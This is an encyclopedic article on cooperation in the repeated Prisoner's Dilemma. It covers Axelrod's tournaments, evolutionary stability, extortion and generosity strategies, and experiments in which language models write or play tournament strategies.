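# Cooperation among language-model agents in evolving Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments

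## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and how a population of players evolves

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Defecting earns a player more points whatever the other does, but both score lower if both defect than if both cooperate. In the repeated (or iterated) Prisoner's Dilemma, the same two players meet for many rounds and can respond to each other's earlier choices. This version is the standard model of cooperation between parties with no authority above them. Since 2024, researchers have entered large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, in tournaments of this game and let the higher-scoring players multiply to see whether cooperation lasts. The design goes back to two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod described in *The Evolution of Cooperation*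 (1984).

### The game

Axelrod used the payoffs below, and most later experiments have kept them. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs are T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator (5); R, the reward for mutual cooperation (3); P, the punishment for mutual defection (1); and S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector (0). Other values would also work, as long as T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. The second condition, here 6 > 5, ensures that steady cooperation, which earns each player 3 points a round, beats taking turns exploiting each other, which averages 2.5.

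In a single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Against a cooperator, a defector earns 5 points instead of 3, and against another defector, 1 instead of 0. Both players can reason this way, so both defect and earn 1 point each, when they would have earned 3 each by cooperating. Playing a fixed number of rounds does not help if both players know the number. In the last round, there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

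Backward induction cannot start when nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose the match continues after each round with probability w, the continuation probability. (Axelrod's w also covers a player's tendency to value later payoffs less.) A player who earns one point every round then expects a total of 1 + w + w² + … = 1/(1 − w). Suppose also that the opponent cooperates at first and afterwards repeats the player's last move. Against this opponent, always cooperating earns R/(1 − w) on average, while always defecting earns T + wP/(1 − w), because the opponent cooperates only in the first round. With w at 0.9, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14; with w at 0.1, they earn about 3.3 and 5.1. Which strategy earns more depends on the payoffs as well as on w.

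Axelrod proved that if w is high enough, no strategy is best against every opponent. For example, it is best to always defect against a player that always defects, but never to defect against a player that cooperates until the first betrayal and then defects forever. These replies differ on the first move, before a player has learned anything about the opponent, so no strategy can be best against both.

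### The classic strategies

A strategy specifies a move, or the probability of each move, for every possible history of play. Experiments with language models use a small set of strategies. The table lists seven of them, with each one's opening move and its probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. These probabilities make up a player's conditional response profile. The definitions of the less obvious strategies come from *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), which reports a series of tournaments between language models and hand-coded programs.

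| Strategy | Opening move | Both cooperated | It cooperated, other defected | It defected, other cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Cooperate | cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always Defect | defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for Tat | cooperate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous Tit for Tat | cooperate | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Suspicious Tit for Tat | defect | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grim Trigger | cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
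| Win-Stay Lose-Shift | cooperate | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Tit for Tat copies the opponent's last move. The generous version still cooperates after one in ten of the opponent's defections, and the suspicious version opens with a defection. Grim Trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects for the rest of the match. Its row in the table is accurate only for play without errors, because its rule depends on the whole match, not just the last round. Win-Stay Lose-Shift repeats its move after earning 5 or 3 and switches after earning 1 or 0, so it keeps exploiting an opponent that never retaliates.

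Some experiments add noise, a fixed chance that a player makes the opposite of the move it intended. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, the first retaliates in the round after that, and they keep taking turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. After the same accident, two Win-Stay Lose-Shift players both defect for one round and then return to cooperating.

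### Axelrod's tournaments

For his first tournament, Axelrod invited people who had published on game theory to send in programs. Fourteen entries came from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, and he added a program that moved at random. Each program played every other program and a copy of itself for 200 rounds. Each player would score 600 points in a match if both always cooperated and 200 if both always defected. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto sent in the simplest entry, Tit for Tat, which won with an average of 504 points a match.

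Eight entries were "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that is never the first to defect, and they took the top eight places with average scores between 472 and 504. The best of the other entries averaged 401. Nice programs earned about 600 points when they played one another, while most of the others lost points to retaliation. An entry called JOSS played Tit for Tat but defected one time in ten after the opponent had cooperated. In its match against Tit for Tat, its first such defection, on move six, set off alternating retaliation, and after another on move 25 both programs defected for the rest of the game. They finished with 241 and 236 points. A more forgiving program, Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won if anybody had entered it. Axelrod had mailed it to the prospective contestants as a sample.

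Axelrod circulated this analysis and called for entries again. He received sixty-two from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists. Contestants no longer knew how long a match would last, because each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last (w = 0.99654). Only Rapoport entered Tit for Tat, and it won again. Some entrants had learned from the first tournament to write forgiving programs, while others had learned to exploit such programs. Tit for Two Tats came 24th, partly because a program called TESTER could defect against it every other round without provoking retaliation. TESTER came 46th. All but one of the top fifteen programs were nice. Axelrod concluded that a successful program avoids being the first to defect, retaliates promptly, returns to cooperation afterwards and is simple enough for an opponent to understand. He also advised players not to envy an opponent's score.

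Tit for Tat illustrates this last piece of advice, since it can never outscore its opponent in a match. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) ranked the programs in the first tournament by matches won instead of total points, and Tit for Tat came last. (Amnon Rapoport wrote this paper, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered Tit for Tat.) They also tried every way of dividing the fifteen programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit for Tat won 11 percent of these two-stage tournaments, while the original runner-up won 30 percent.

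Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did a similar check of the second tournament in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restoring the surviving Fortran programs and running the contest 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won about 63 percent of the runs and an entry by Otto Borufsen about 31 percent, so Axelrod could have had a different winner with different random draws. They also found from his report that he had drawn five match lengths beforehand and used them for every pair, rather than ending matches at random during play. After adding newer strategies, they judged that the original field had been especially favourable to Tit for Tat. The advantage of nice programs as a group looks more robust. In the two-stage tournaments of Rapoport and colleagues, the eight nice entries together took 99.7 percent of the wins.

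Axelrod's follow-up was the precursor to the evolutionary experiments with language models. To see what would happen if people kept submitting what had worked, he made each program's share of the next generation increase with its score against the current mix. By the fifth generation the eleven lowest-ranking programs had shrunk to half their initial size, and by the fiftieth the bottom third had virtually disappeared. Tit for Tat led throughout. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, spread for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. Then the weaker programs died out, its score fell, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct.

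Axelrod called this simulation ecological because no new strategy could appear in it. He reserved "evolutionary" for processes in which mutation introduces new strategies. *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports that he later used such a process, a genetic method, to evolve a high-performing strategy from a base set of only 12 strategies.

### Play, score, copy, replace

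Evolutionary tournaments repeat four steps. The players play their matches. Each player's payoffs add up to a score called fitness. The experimenter then chooses players to copy, using a rule that favours high fitness, and the copies replace other players. Studies differ mainly in how they copy and replace players.

A Moran process keeps the population at a fixed size by replacing one player at a time. At each step, it copies a player chosen with probability proportional to fitness, and the copy replaces a player chosen at random. This repeats until all players are of one type, a state known as fixation. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) used this process in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They had two language models from 2024 write strategies with an aggressive, a cooperative or a neutral attitude, and measured the payoff per round for each attitude against the others. Their figures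 for ChatGPT-4o under the plainest prompt, without noise, are enough to work through one update in a population with one player of each attitude.

| Player | Payoffs against the other two | Fitness | Share of total fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2.09 + 2.26 | 4.35 | 32.4% |
| Cooperative | 1.55 + 2.99 | 4.54 | 33.8% |
| Neutral | 1.55 + 2.99 | 4.54 | 33.8% |

The aggressive player beats both of its opponents and still has the lowest fitness, because the other two earn nearly 3 points a round from each other. The last column gives the probability that the process copies each player. The copy replaces one of the three players, chosen with equal probability, and the player that was copied can itself be replaced. The probability that the neutral player is copied and the aggressive player is replaced is therefore 0.338 × 1/3, or about 11 percent. The population then has two neutral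 players and one cooperative player, all with a fitness of 5.98, so chance alone determines which of the two types takes over. The aggressive type cannot return, because the process has no mutation.

Selection is weak in a population this small. This one update has a 22.5 percent chance of removing the aggressive player and a 21.6 percent chance of producing a second one. If a copy of the aggressive player replaces the neutral one, the advantage shifts to the aggressive players, who earn 3.90 each while the lone cooperative player earns 3.10. Cooperative players need other cooperative players to do well, much as HARRINGTON needed strategies it could exploit.

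Other update rules depend less on chance. Payne and Alloui-Cros replaced a whole population of 24 after each phase of play. To set the new number of copies of each strategy, they divided its average score per move by the mean over all strategies, squared the result, multiplied it by the current number of copies, rounded to a whole number and then adjusted the total back to 24. Squaring strengthens selection, but rounding can cancel it, because a strategy with two copies has to score about 12 percent above the mean before rounding gives it a third. Strategies may therefore differ in score even when the population does not change.

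### Where the language model comes in

A language model can choose every move itself. Payne and Alloui-Cros gave each model the payoffs, the earlier moves and the chance that the match would end after the round (the termination probability, 1 − w). They told it to maximise its total score and asked for a written rationale followed by a C or a D. Nobody writes down the strategy in this design, so researchers infer it from the moves, for instance by calculating the conditional response profile. Cooperation is "emergent" here if it appears as a pattern in the moves that the instructions did not ask for. Selection adds more instances of the same model with the same prompt, so later generations learn nothing from earlier ones.

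A model can instead write a complete strategy once, before play starts. Willis and colleagues asked for a strategy in ordinary language, had ChatGPT-4o turn it into a Python function and checked the code by hand. No model took part in the matches. They chose this method because people can inspect a written strategy before using it, and because Fan and colleagues had found in 2024 that models choosing one move at a time miss patterns as basic as an opponent copying them. They collected 25 strategies for each attitude, and a player draws one of these at random for each match, so the Moran process copies the attitude rather than a particular strategy. The cooperative strategies cooperate because the prompt told the model to write them that way, so it would be odd to call their cooperation emergent. Willis and colleagues use "emergent" for collective outcomes, such as which attitude takes over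 the population, which the prompt does not determine.

Finally, a model can rewrite strategies between generations. It receives an existing strategy and returns a changed version, which competes in the next round of selection. This rewriting serves as mutation and makes the process evolutionary in Axelrod's sense, because the population can come to contain rules that nobody supplied at the start. "Emergent" can then refer to the content of a strategy, such as a new way of punishing defection. New wording is weak evidence of a new strategy, because two programs with quite different text may play identically. Researchers can tell whether anything new has appeared only by comparing the programs' moves.

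### Enforcement and welfare

Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that selfish individuals could not cooperate without a strong government. To test whether they could, Axelrod assumed that the players have "no mechanism" for making "enforceable threats or commitments". This excludes external enforcement, meaning any party or device outside the players that can impose, guarantee or punish moves, such as a binding contract, a regulator or a tax on defection. Axelrod also ruled out leaving the match, changing the other player's payoffs and learning how an opponent had treated third parties. A player can therefore influence its opponent only through its own later moves, including retaliation.

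An instruction to write a cooperative strategy is harder to classify. It does not bind anyone during a match, so it is not enforcement in the sense just given. But it comes from outside, and when cooperation depends on it, we learn little about what players would do if told only to score well.

Welfare is the average payoff per player per round across the whole population. This average is 3 when both players cooperate, 2.5 when one exploits the other, and 1 when both defect, so welfare is highest when everybody always cooperates. A Moran process does not use welfare to decide which player is copied or replaced. In the population of three above, welfare starts at 2.24. There is an 11.3 percent chance that a copy of the neutral player replaces the aggressive one, which raises welfare to 2.99, and a 10.8 percent chance that a copy of the aggressive player replaces the neutral one, which lowers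 it to 1.82.

Welfare in this sense also excludes anyone outside the game. In one of Axelrod's examples, two firms that dominate an industry cooperate by keeping their prices high, and their customers pay more.

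## What theory predicts about cooperation under selection

When higher-scoring players multiply, cooperation lasts only if defectors cannot invade, meaning that a rare defector earns less than the cooperators around it. Defectors can invade a population of unconditional cooperators, because cooperators earn 3 points a round from each other and a lone defector earns 5 from them. Tit for Tat, which copies its opponent's last move, can resist defectors if matches last long enough.

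### When Tit for Tat resists invasion

A rare newcomer among Tit for Tat players plays almost entirely against Tit for Tat. The residents are therefore safe if no strategy can earn more against Tit for Tat than the R/(1 − w) that Tit for Tat earns against itself. Tit for Tat responds only to the last move, so at any moment it is about to either cooperate or defect, and the best reply to each stays the same throughout the match. This leaves only three patterns of play to compare: always cooperating, always defecting, and alternating between defection and cooperation.

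Always Defect earns T + wP/(1 − w) from Tit for Tat. This is no more than R/(1 − w) if

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

An alternator that starts with a defection earns T, then S, then T again, which comes to (T + wS)/(1 − w²). It does no better than Tit for Tat if

w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

The alternator gains T − R by defecting on a cooperator and loses R − S in the next round, when it cooperates and Tit for Tat retaliates. The next round happens only with probability w, so the alternator gains nothing overall if w(R − S) is at least T − R.

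With the usual payoffs, the thresholds are 1/2 for Always Defect and 2/3 for the alternator. Tit for Tat must meet both, so it resists invasion when w is at least 2/3, as Axelrod proved in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Testing it only against Always Defect can therefore be misleading. At w = 0.6, Tit for Tat earns 7.5 points against itself, which is more than the 6.5 Always Defect earns against it but less than the 7.8 an alternator earns.

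| | w = 0.9 | w = 0.75 | w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rounds in a match | 10 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Tit for Tat against itself | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Always Defect against Tit for Tat | 14 | 8 | 5.3 |
| Alternator against Tit for Tat | 26.3 | 11.4 | 5.3 |

When the continuation probability is 0.9 or 0.75, no strategy can invade Tit for Tat, although the alternator comes close to invading at 0.75. At 0.25, most matches end after one round, so Tit for Tat usually has no chance to retaliate, and both challengers can invade.

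### How Tit for Tat can replace defectors

Tit for Tat can resist defectors more easily than it can spread among them. At w = 0.9, it earns 9 points against a defector, because it loses the first round and earns 1 in each later round. Two defectors each earn 10 against each other, so a lone Tit for Tat player does slightly worse than the defectors around it. To spread, it needs other Tit for Tat players, and the payoffs determine how many.

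| Points per match at w = 0.9 | Against Tit for Tat | Against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for Tat** | 30 | 9 |
| **Always Defect** | 14 | 10 |

If a fraction x of a large population plays Tit for Tat, the rest play Always Defect, and players meet at random, Tit for Tat earns 30x + 9(1 − x) on average and Always Defect earns 14x + 10(1 − x). Tit for Tat earns more when 17x > 1, so it spreads once its share of the population exceeds its invasion barrier of 1/17, or about 6 percent. At w = 0.75 the barrier is 1/5, and at w = 0.25 no share is large enough.

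Both uniform populations are therefore stable at w = 0.9. A few defectors among Tit for Tat players earn about 14 points a match, while the residents earn about 30. A few Tit for Tat players among defectors earn about 9, while the residents earn about 10. Selection alone keeps a large population on whichever side of the barrier it started, so the starting mix can determine the outcome of an evolutionary tournament.

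Fewer Tit for Tat players are needed to outscore defectors if they meet each other more often than they would by chance. Suppose they are so rare that defectors hardly ever meet one, but they play a fraction p of their matches against each other. They then earn 30p + 9(1 − p), which exceeds the defectors' 10 once p is above 1/21. Axelrod used this calculation to explain how cooperation could begin in a small cluster. Clustering does not help defectors, because they earn less from each other than from Tit for Tat.

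### Why no strategy is safe for ever

No strategy can invade a population of Tit for Tat by earning more, but one that earns the same can still spread. Always Cooperate, for example, never defects, so Tit for Tat never retaliates against it. In a population of only these two strategies, both earn 30 points in every match. Selection therefore favors neither, and their shares change only by chance, a process called neutral drift.

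Drift matters because unconditional cooperators are easy to exploit. At w = 0.9, a defector earns 50 points from Always Cooperate and 14 from Tit for Tat, while the residents earn 30 from each other, so the defector does better than they do once Always Cooperate makes up more than 4/9 of the population. Cooperation may still recover, because Tit for Tat earns 9 points from each defector and Always Cooperate earns none, so Tit for Tat gains on Always Cooperate as defectors spread. But if drift has made Tit for Tat rare, the defectors take over.

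A strategy is evolutionarily stable, in the biologist's sense, if every rare mutant either earns less against the residents who play that strategy than they earn against each other, or earns the same against them but less against its own kind than the residents earn against it. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, is stable in this sense. If nobody makes mistakes, two players of the same pure strategy always produce the same sequence of moves. A mutant that would act differently only after a different sequence therefore earns the same as the residents, until a third strategy brings that sequence about.

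Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row, is such a mutant in a population of Tit for Tat. The two always cooperate with each other. If some players of Suspicious Tit for Tat, which is Tit for Tat with an opening defection, then appear, they and Tit for Tat take turns defecting, and Tit for Tat earns 23.7 points a match at w = 0.9. Tit for Two Tats overlooks the opening defection and earns 27. This is consistent with Axelrod's threshold, which guarantees only that no rare newcomer earns more than the residents. But Boyd and Lorberbaum concluded that the instability cast doubt on several of his claims about how reciprocity evolves.

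*In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) extended the argument to every equilibrium of the repeated game with a large enough w. Some neutral mutant can always drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. The same process can end universal defection. Suspicious Tit for Tat always defects against Always Defect, so it can drift into a population of defectors. Once Suspicious Tit for Tat is common, a strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its opponent can establish cooperation with it. At w = 0.9, this strategy earns 27 points from Suspicious Tit for Tat, while the residents earn 10 from each other.

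In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) used simulations to look for these paths. They represented each strategy as a small machine in which each state specifies a move and which state comes next, depending on the opponent's move. Mutation could add or delete a state, change its move or change a transition, so strategies had no fixed limit on their complexity. Populations of 512 and 1,024 players, with w at 0.75 and a temptation payoff of 4, moved repeatedly between cooperation and defection. Such cycles do not require complicated strategies, since Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, found them in finite populations with only Always Defect, Always Cooperate and Tit for Tat.

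These results make it risky to judge cooperation by the last generation of a short run. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a 1993 study by David Fogel, who saw cooperation emerge among 100 players but mostly ran his simulations for 200 generations, too few to check whether it would collapse. Kristian Lindgren's 1991 simulations ran for up to 90,000 generations and showed cycles. García and van Veelen also argue that cooperation depends less on how sophisticated the strategies are than on which mutations appear. For example, a process that often produces unconditional cooperators gives defectors more opportunities than one that rarely does.

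### Mistakes and forgiveness

Noise can remove the tied scores that allow neutral drift. Mistakes produce sequences of moves that would otherwise never occur, so strategies that differ only in how they respond to those sequences earn different scores. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence. Tit for Tat is not. If another Tit for Tat player defects by accident, retaliating leads the two to alternate defections and earns 26.3 points at w = 0.9, while overlooking the mistake earns 30.

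Strategies that never overlook mistakes can lose many points. Two Tit for Tat players in a very long match spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare mistakes are. One mistake starts alternating retaliation, and another may turn it into mutual defection or restore cooperation. Their average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, compared with 3 without mistakes. Players lose less in shorter matches with few mistakes, because many of these matches end before a mistake occurs.

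Generosity is one remedy. A generous player cooperates after a defection with some probability q. If two such players fall into retaliation, it takes an average of 1/q replies before one of them forgives, or ten replies when q is 0.1 and three when it is 1/3. Too much generosity makes exploitation pay, however, so q has an upper limit. In *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations* (1992), Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations of players that respond only to the opponent's last move. Tit for Tat helped to displace the defectors, but a more generous version then replaced it, with q near

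min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}.

The formula gives the smaller of two limits on q, set by the same challengers as before. In a long match, an alternator earns T when it defects and an average of qR + (1 − q)S when it cooperates. Alternating does no better than steady cooperation if q is at most 1 − (T − R)/(R − S), which is 1/3 with the usual payoffs. Always Defect earns an average of qT + (1 − q)P a round, which is no more than R if q is at most (R − P)/(T − P), or 1/2 with the same payoffs. The smaller limit is therefore 1/3.

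Shorter matches support less generosity, because a match may end before the retaliation that would deter a defector. Including w changes the alternator's limit to 1 − (T − R)/(w(R − S)), which is about 0.26 at w = 0.9 and 0.11 at w = 0.75. The commonly used value of 0.1 is below both limits, but only slightly below the second.

Contrition deals with mistakes without forgiving an opponent's deliberate defections. A contrite Tit for Tat player that defects by accident accepts one retaliation and keeps cooperating, so its opponent cooperates again. Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod compared the remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995). Generous Tit for Tat did very well when the other players had not adapted to noise. Once they had adapted, contrite Tit for Tat did better, because it restored cooperation quickly without risking exploitation.

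Win-Stay Lose-Shift recovers from mistakes against copies of itself and blocks the drift towards Always Cooperate. If it accidentally defects against Always Cooperate, it earns 5 points and keeps defecting, so the two strategies no longer tie and Always Cooperate's share of the population falls. Nowak and Sigmund proposed in 1993 that Win-Stay Lose-Shift was better than Tit for Tat in this kind of environment, but Wu and Axelrod found that it was not robust.

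Win-Stay Lose-Shift is vulnerable because it tries cooperation again after every round of mutual defection. Always Defect therefore alternates between 5 points and 1 against it, averaging 3 points a round in a long match, the same as Win-Stay Lose-Shift earns against itself. At w = 0.9, Always Defect scores 31.1 points against Win-Stay Lose-Shift, which scores 30 against itself, because the defector gets its 5 first. Win-Stay Lose-Shift is more secure when the payoff for defecting on a cooperator is lower relative to the payoff for mutual cooperation, so its success in one version of the game may not carry over to another.

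### Extortion and generosity

Without noise, Tit for Tat and its more forgiving variants never outscore an opponent. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered that a player can instead force an unequal division. They called their strategies "zero-determinant" after a step in the proof. A player chooses its conditional response profile so that the two long-run average scores must lie on a straight line whatever the opponent does. A longer memory does not help the opponent to escape. In one version, the player fixes the opponent's score anywhere between P and R. In another, extortion, it enforces

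own score − P = χ × (opponent's score − P),

where χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. The player's gain over mutual defection is then always χ times the opponent's.

An example from Press and Dyson has χ = 3. The extortioner cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after it cooperated and the other defected, 7/26 after it defected and the other cooperated, and never after mutual defection. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It averages 3.73 points a round and the opponent averages 1.91, so their gains over mutual defection are 2.73 and 0.91. The opponent cannot improve its score by resisting, because if it always defects, both players end up with 1 point a round. As χ increases, however, the opponent's best score falls towards 1, so it has less reason to cooperate.

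Press and Dyson tested extortion against an "evolutionary" player that adjusts its strategy in small steps to raise its own score. With χ at 5, the adapting player ended up cooperating fully in every run. They distinguished this player from one that realises its opponent may also change, and can therefore refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better offer. The match then becomes a bargaining problem. In both cases, the extortioner needs another player it can extort.

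In a single evolving population, successful extortioners multiply and meet each other. Two extortioners cannot both have three times the other's gain above 1 point unless both gains are zero, so each earns 1 point a round. A player using a generous strategy instead accepts the larger share of any shortfall from R, the 3 points each player earns for mutual cooperation. For example, a player can keep its opponent's shortfall at two-thirds of its own by always cooperating after the opponent cooperated, cooperating with probability 1/13 after only the opponent defected, and cooperating with probability 2/13 after both defected. The equations for the two players' scores give the following averages.

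| Points per round | Against the extortioner | Against the generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1 | 1.86 |
| **Generous player** | 1.29 | 3 |

The extortioner beats the generous player by 1.86 to 1.29 when they meet. But against either type of opponent, the generous player earns more than an extortioner would, so in a large population the generous strategy spreads from any starting share. In a small population, winning a match matters more. A lone generous player earns less than the extortioners when there are two of them, ties with them when there are three, and earns more only when there are four or more.

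Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, simulated all strategies that respond to the last round and confirmed that population size matters. They mainly studied the donation game, a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other a larger benefit b. With their settings, selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten players. Strategies resembling Win-Stay Lose-Shift became common in larger populations, and average payoffs rose with population size.

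Extortioners still helped cooperation to begin. In a population of unconditional defectors, they earn the same as the defectors, so they can drift in, and Win-Stay Lose-Shift can then replace them. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) likewise found that coercive strategies evolve into less coercive ones, this time with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. But they also found that extortioners can be stable if they can recognise each other, because they can then exploit outsiders without exploiting their own kind.

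Separate populations are another exception. Hilbe and colleagues simulated games between hosts and the microbes living in them, with no games within either group, and let the microbes evolve faster. The hosts evolved extortion strategies and took more than 90 percent of the surplus on average. Extortion lasted because the hosts never played each other and changed too slowly to switch to outright defection when their partners became cooperative.

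In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) worked out how generous a player can be without being replaced by a mutant. In a donation game with N players and weak selection, selection favors no strategy replacing a generous zero-determinant player if the opponent's shortfall from R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) of the player's own. The fraction is about 0.51 for 100 players and approaches one half as N grows. In a large population, a generous player can therefore fall short of R by up to about twice as much as a defecting opponent and still meet this condition.

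When Stewart and Plotkin started populations of 100 with extortion strategies and allowed only zero-determinant mutants, the populations evolved towards generosity. When they allowed every strategy that responds to the last round, all but very small populations spent over 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as they would have by chance. Evolution also favoured strategies near Win-Stay Lose-Shift, consistent with Hilbe and colleagues' results, although Stewart and Plotkin found a mutant that could replace Win-Stay Lose-Shift. Both groups assumed endless matches and rare mutations drawn from a fixed range of strategies, conditions that a short tournament may not meet.

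### Chance in finite populations

In a large population, Tit for Tat cannot spread among defectors until its share of the population passes the invasion barrier. In a small population, it may start from a single player and pass the barrier by luck. The chance that a single newcomer's strategy eventually takes over the population is called its fixation probability. Selection favours the takeover if this probability is higher than that of a neutral newcomer, whose strategy has no effect on anybody's payoff. In a Moran process, one member of the starting population eventually becomes the ancestor of everybody. If payoffs make no difference, each of the N members is equally likely to be that ancestor, so a neutral newcomer's fixation probability is 1/N.

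Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, applied this test to Tit for Tat. Let rᵢ be the fitness of a defector divided by that of a Tit for Tat player when i members of the population play Tit for Tat. The fixation probability of one Tit for Tat player among defectors is then

1/(1 + r₁ + r₁r₂ + … + r₁r₂…rₙ), with n = N − 1.

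In a population of ten players, with w = 0.9 and fitness equal to the average payoff per match, a lone Tit for Tat player earns 9 points and each defector about 10.4, so r₁ is 1.16. If chance produces a second Tit for Tat player, each of the two earns 11.3 and each defector 10.9, so selection favors Tit for Tat from then on. The formula gives a lone Tit for Tat player a 17 percent chance of taking over, compared with 10 percent for a neutral newcomer. A single defector among nine Tit for Tat players has a 0.7 percent chance.

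In this example, selection works against the first Tit for Tat player but favours its eventual takeover. In an infinite population, a rare mutant that selection works against cannot take over. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues counted eight possible patterns of selection between two strategies in *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, compared with three in infinite populations.

Nowak and colleagues derived a test for pairs of strategies that each do best against their own kind, such as Tit for Tat and Always Defect in long enough matches. Under weak selection in a large population, selection favours a newcomer replacing the resident strategy if the newcomer's invasion barrier is below one-third, meaning that it earns more than the resident when it makes up a third of the population. At w = 0.9, Tit for Tat earns 16 points a match at that share and Always Defect earns 11.3. Tit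 for Tat passes the test both at w = 0.9, where its barrier is 1/17, and at w = 0.75, where it is 1/5. With the usual payoffs, it passes only if matches average more than three rounds, which means w above 2/3.

Weak selection means that payoffs have only a small effect on a player's chance of being copied. This assumption matters because selection opposes a newcomer until it crosses its barrier. At a fixed strength of selection, the chance of crossing falls toward zero as the population grows. The population can also be too small, because helping a competitor puts a player at a disadvantage when there are few others. For weak selection, a more exact version of the rule gives a minimum population of four players at w = 0.9 and ten at w = 0.75. Nowak and colleagues concluded that populations of intermediate size are best for starting cooperation.

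The one-third rule compares only two strategies, and most of the theory above concerns players with short memories. *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2018) reports fixation probabilities for every pair of 164 strategies, many of them much more elaborate. Strategies with long memories outperformed many that do well in ordinary two-player matches. The researchers also used evolutionary algorithms to train strategies for the Moran process. Those trained to maximise their total payoff were the best invaders, while the best at resisting invasion used a handshake, an opening series of moves by which copies of a strategy recognise each other.

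## Tournaments in which language models choose every move

Evolutionary theory mostly deals with fixed strategies, but a language model that chooses each move may play differently when the match length or the opponents change. Payne and Alloui-Cros included such models in seven evolutionary tournaments and asked them to explain every move. They concluded that models from different companies have distinct and persistent styles of play, and that the models reason about the game rather than just recall what they have read about it.

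### The seven tournaments

Six of the tournaments began with 24 players, two copies each of twelve types. Ten types were hand-coded programs, including Tit for Tat, its generous and suspicious versions, Grim Trigger and Win-Stay Lose-Shift. Of the other five programs, Random cooperates half the time and Alternator switches between cooperation and defection. Prober defects on its second move, then plays Tit for Tat if the opponent does not retaliate and defects from then on if it does. Gradual answers a defection with as many defections as the opponent has made so far, then cooperates twice. Bayesian estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is playing and chooses the best reply to the most likely one.

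The other two types were language models, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Two tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, Payne and Alloui-Cros's "basic" models, and four used the more advanced GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The seventh tournament had 20 players: four copies each of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Bayesian and Random. All three companies have since replaced these models, so the results may not hold for current ones.

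Each tournament had five phases. In each phase every player met every other player once, so 24 players played 276 matches. After each round, a match had a 10, 25 or 75 percent chance of ending, depending on the tournament, and no match went past 30 rounds. Matches therefore averaged about 9.6, 4 and 1.3 rounds. Tit for Tat can resist invasion when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 percent, but not when it is 75 percent. In one of the 10 percent tournaments, Payne and Alloui-Cros put a Random player back into the population in each phase and called this mutation. The language models made 31,949 moves in all.

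None of the ten programs in the field always defects. Five never defect first, and they reward steady cooperation. A cooperative language model could therefore do well in the longer matches without facing a population of defectors.

### Rounding and resizing

The update rule multiplies a strategy's number of copies by the square of its relative fitness (its average score per move divided by the mean) and rounds the result. A strategy with n copies needed a relative fitness of at least √(1 + 1/(2n)) to gain a copy and lost one if it fell below √(1 − 1/(2n)). For two copies, these limits are about 1.118 and 0.866.

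| Copies | Relative fitness needed to gain a copy | Relative fitness below which it loses a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.225 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 1.118 | 0.866 |
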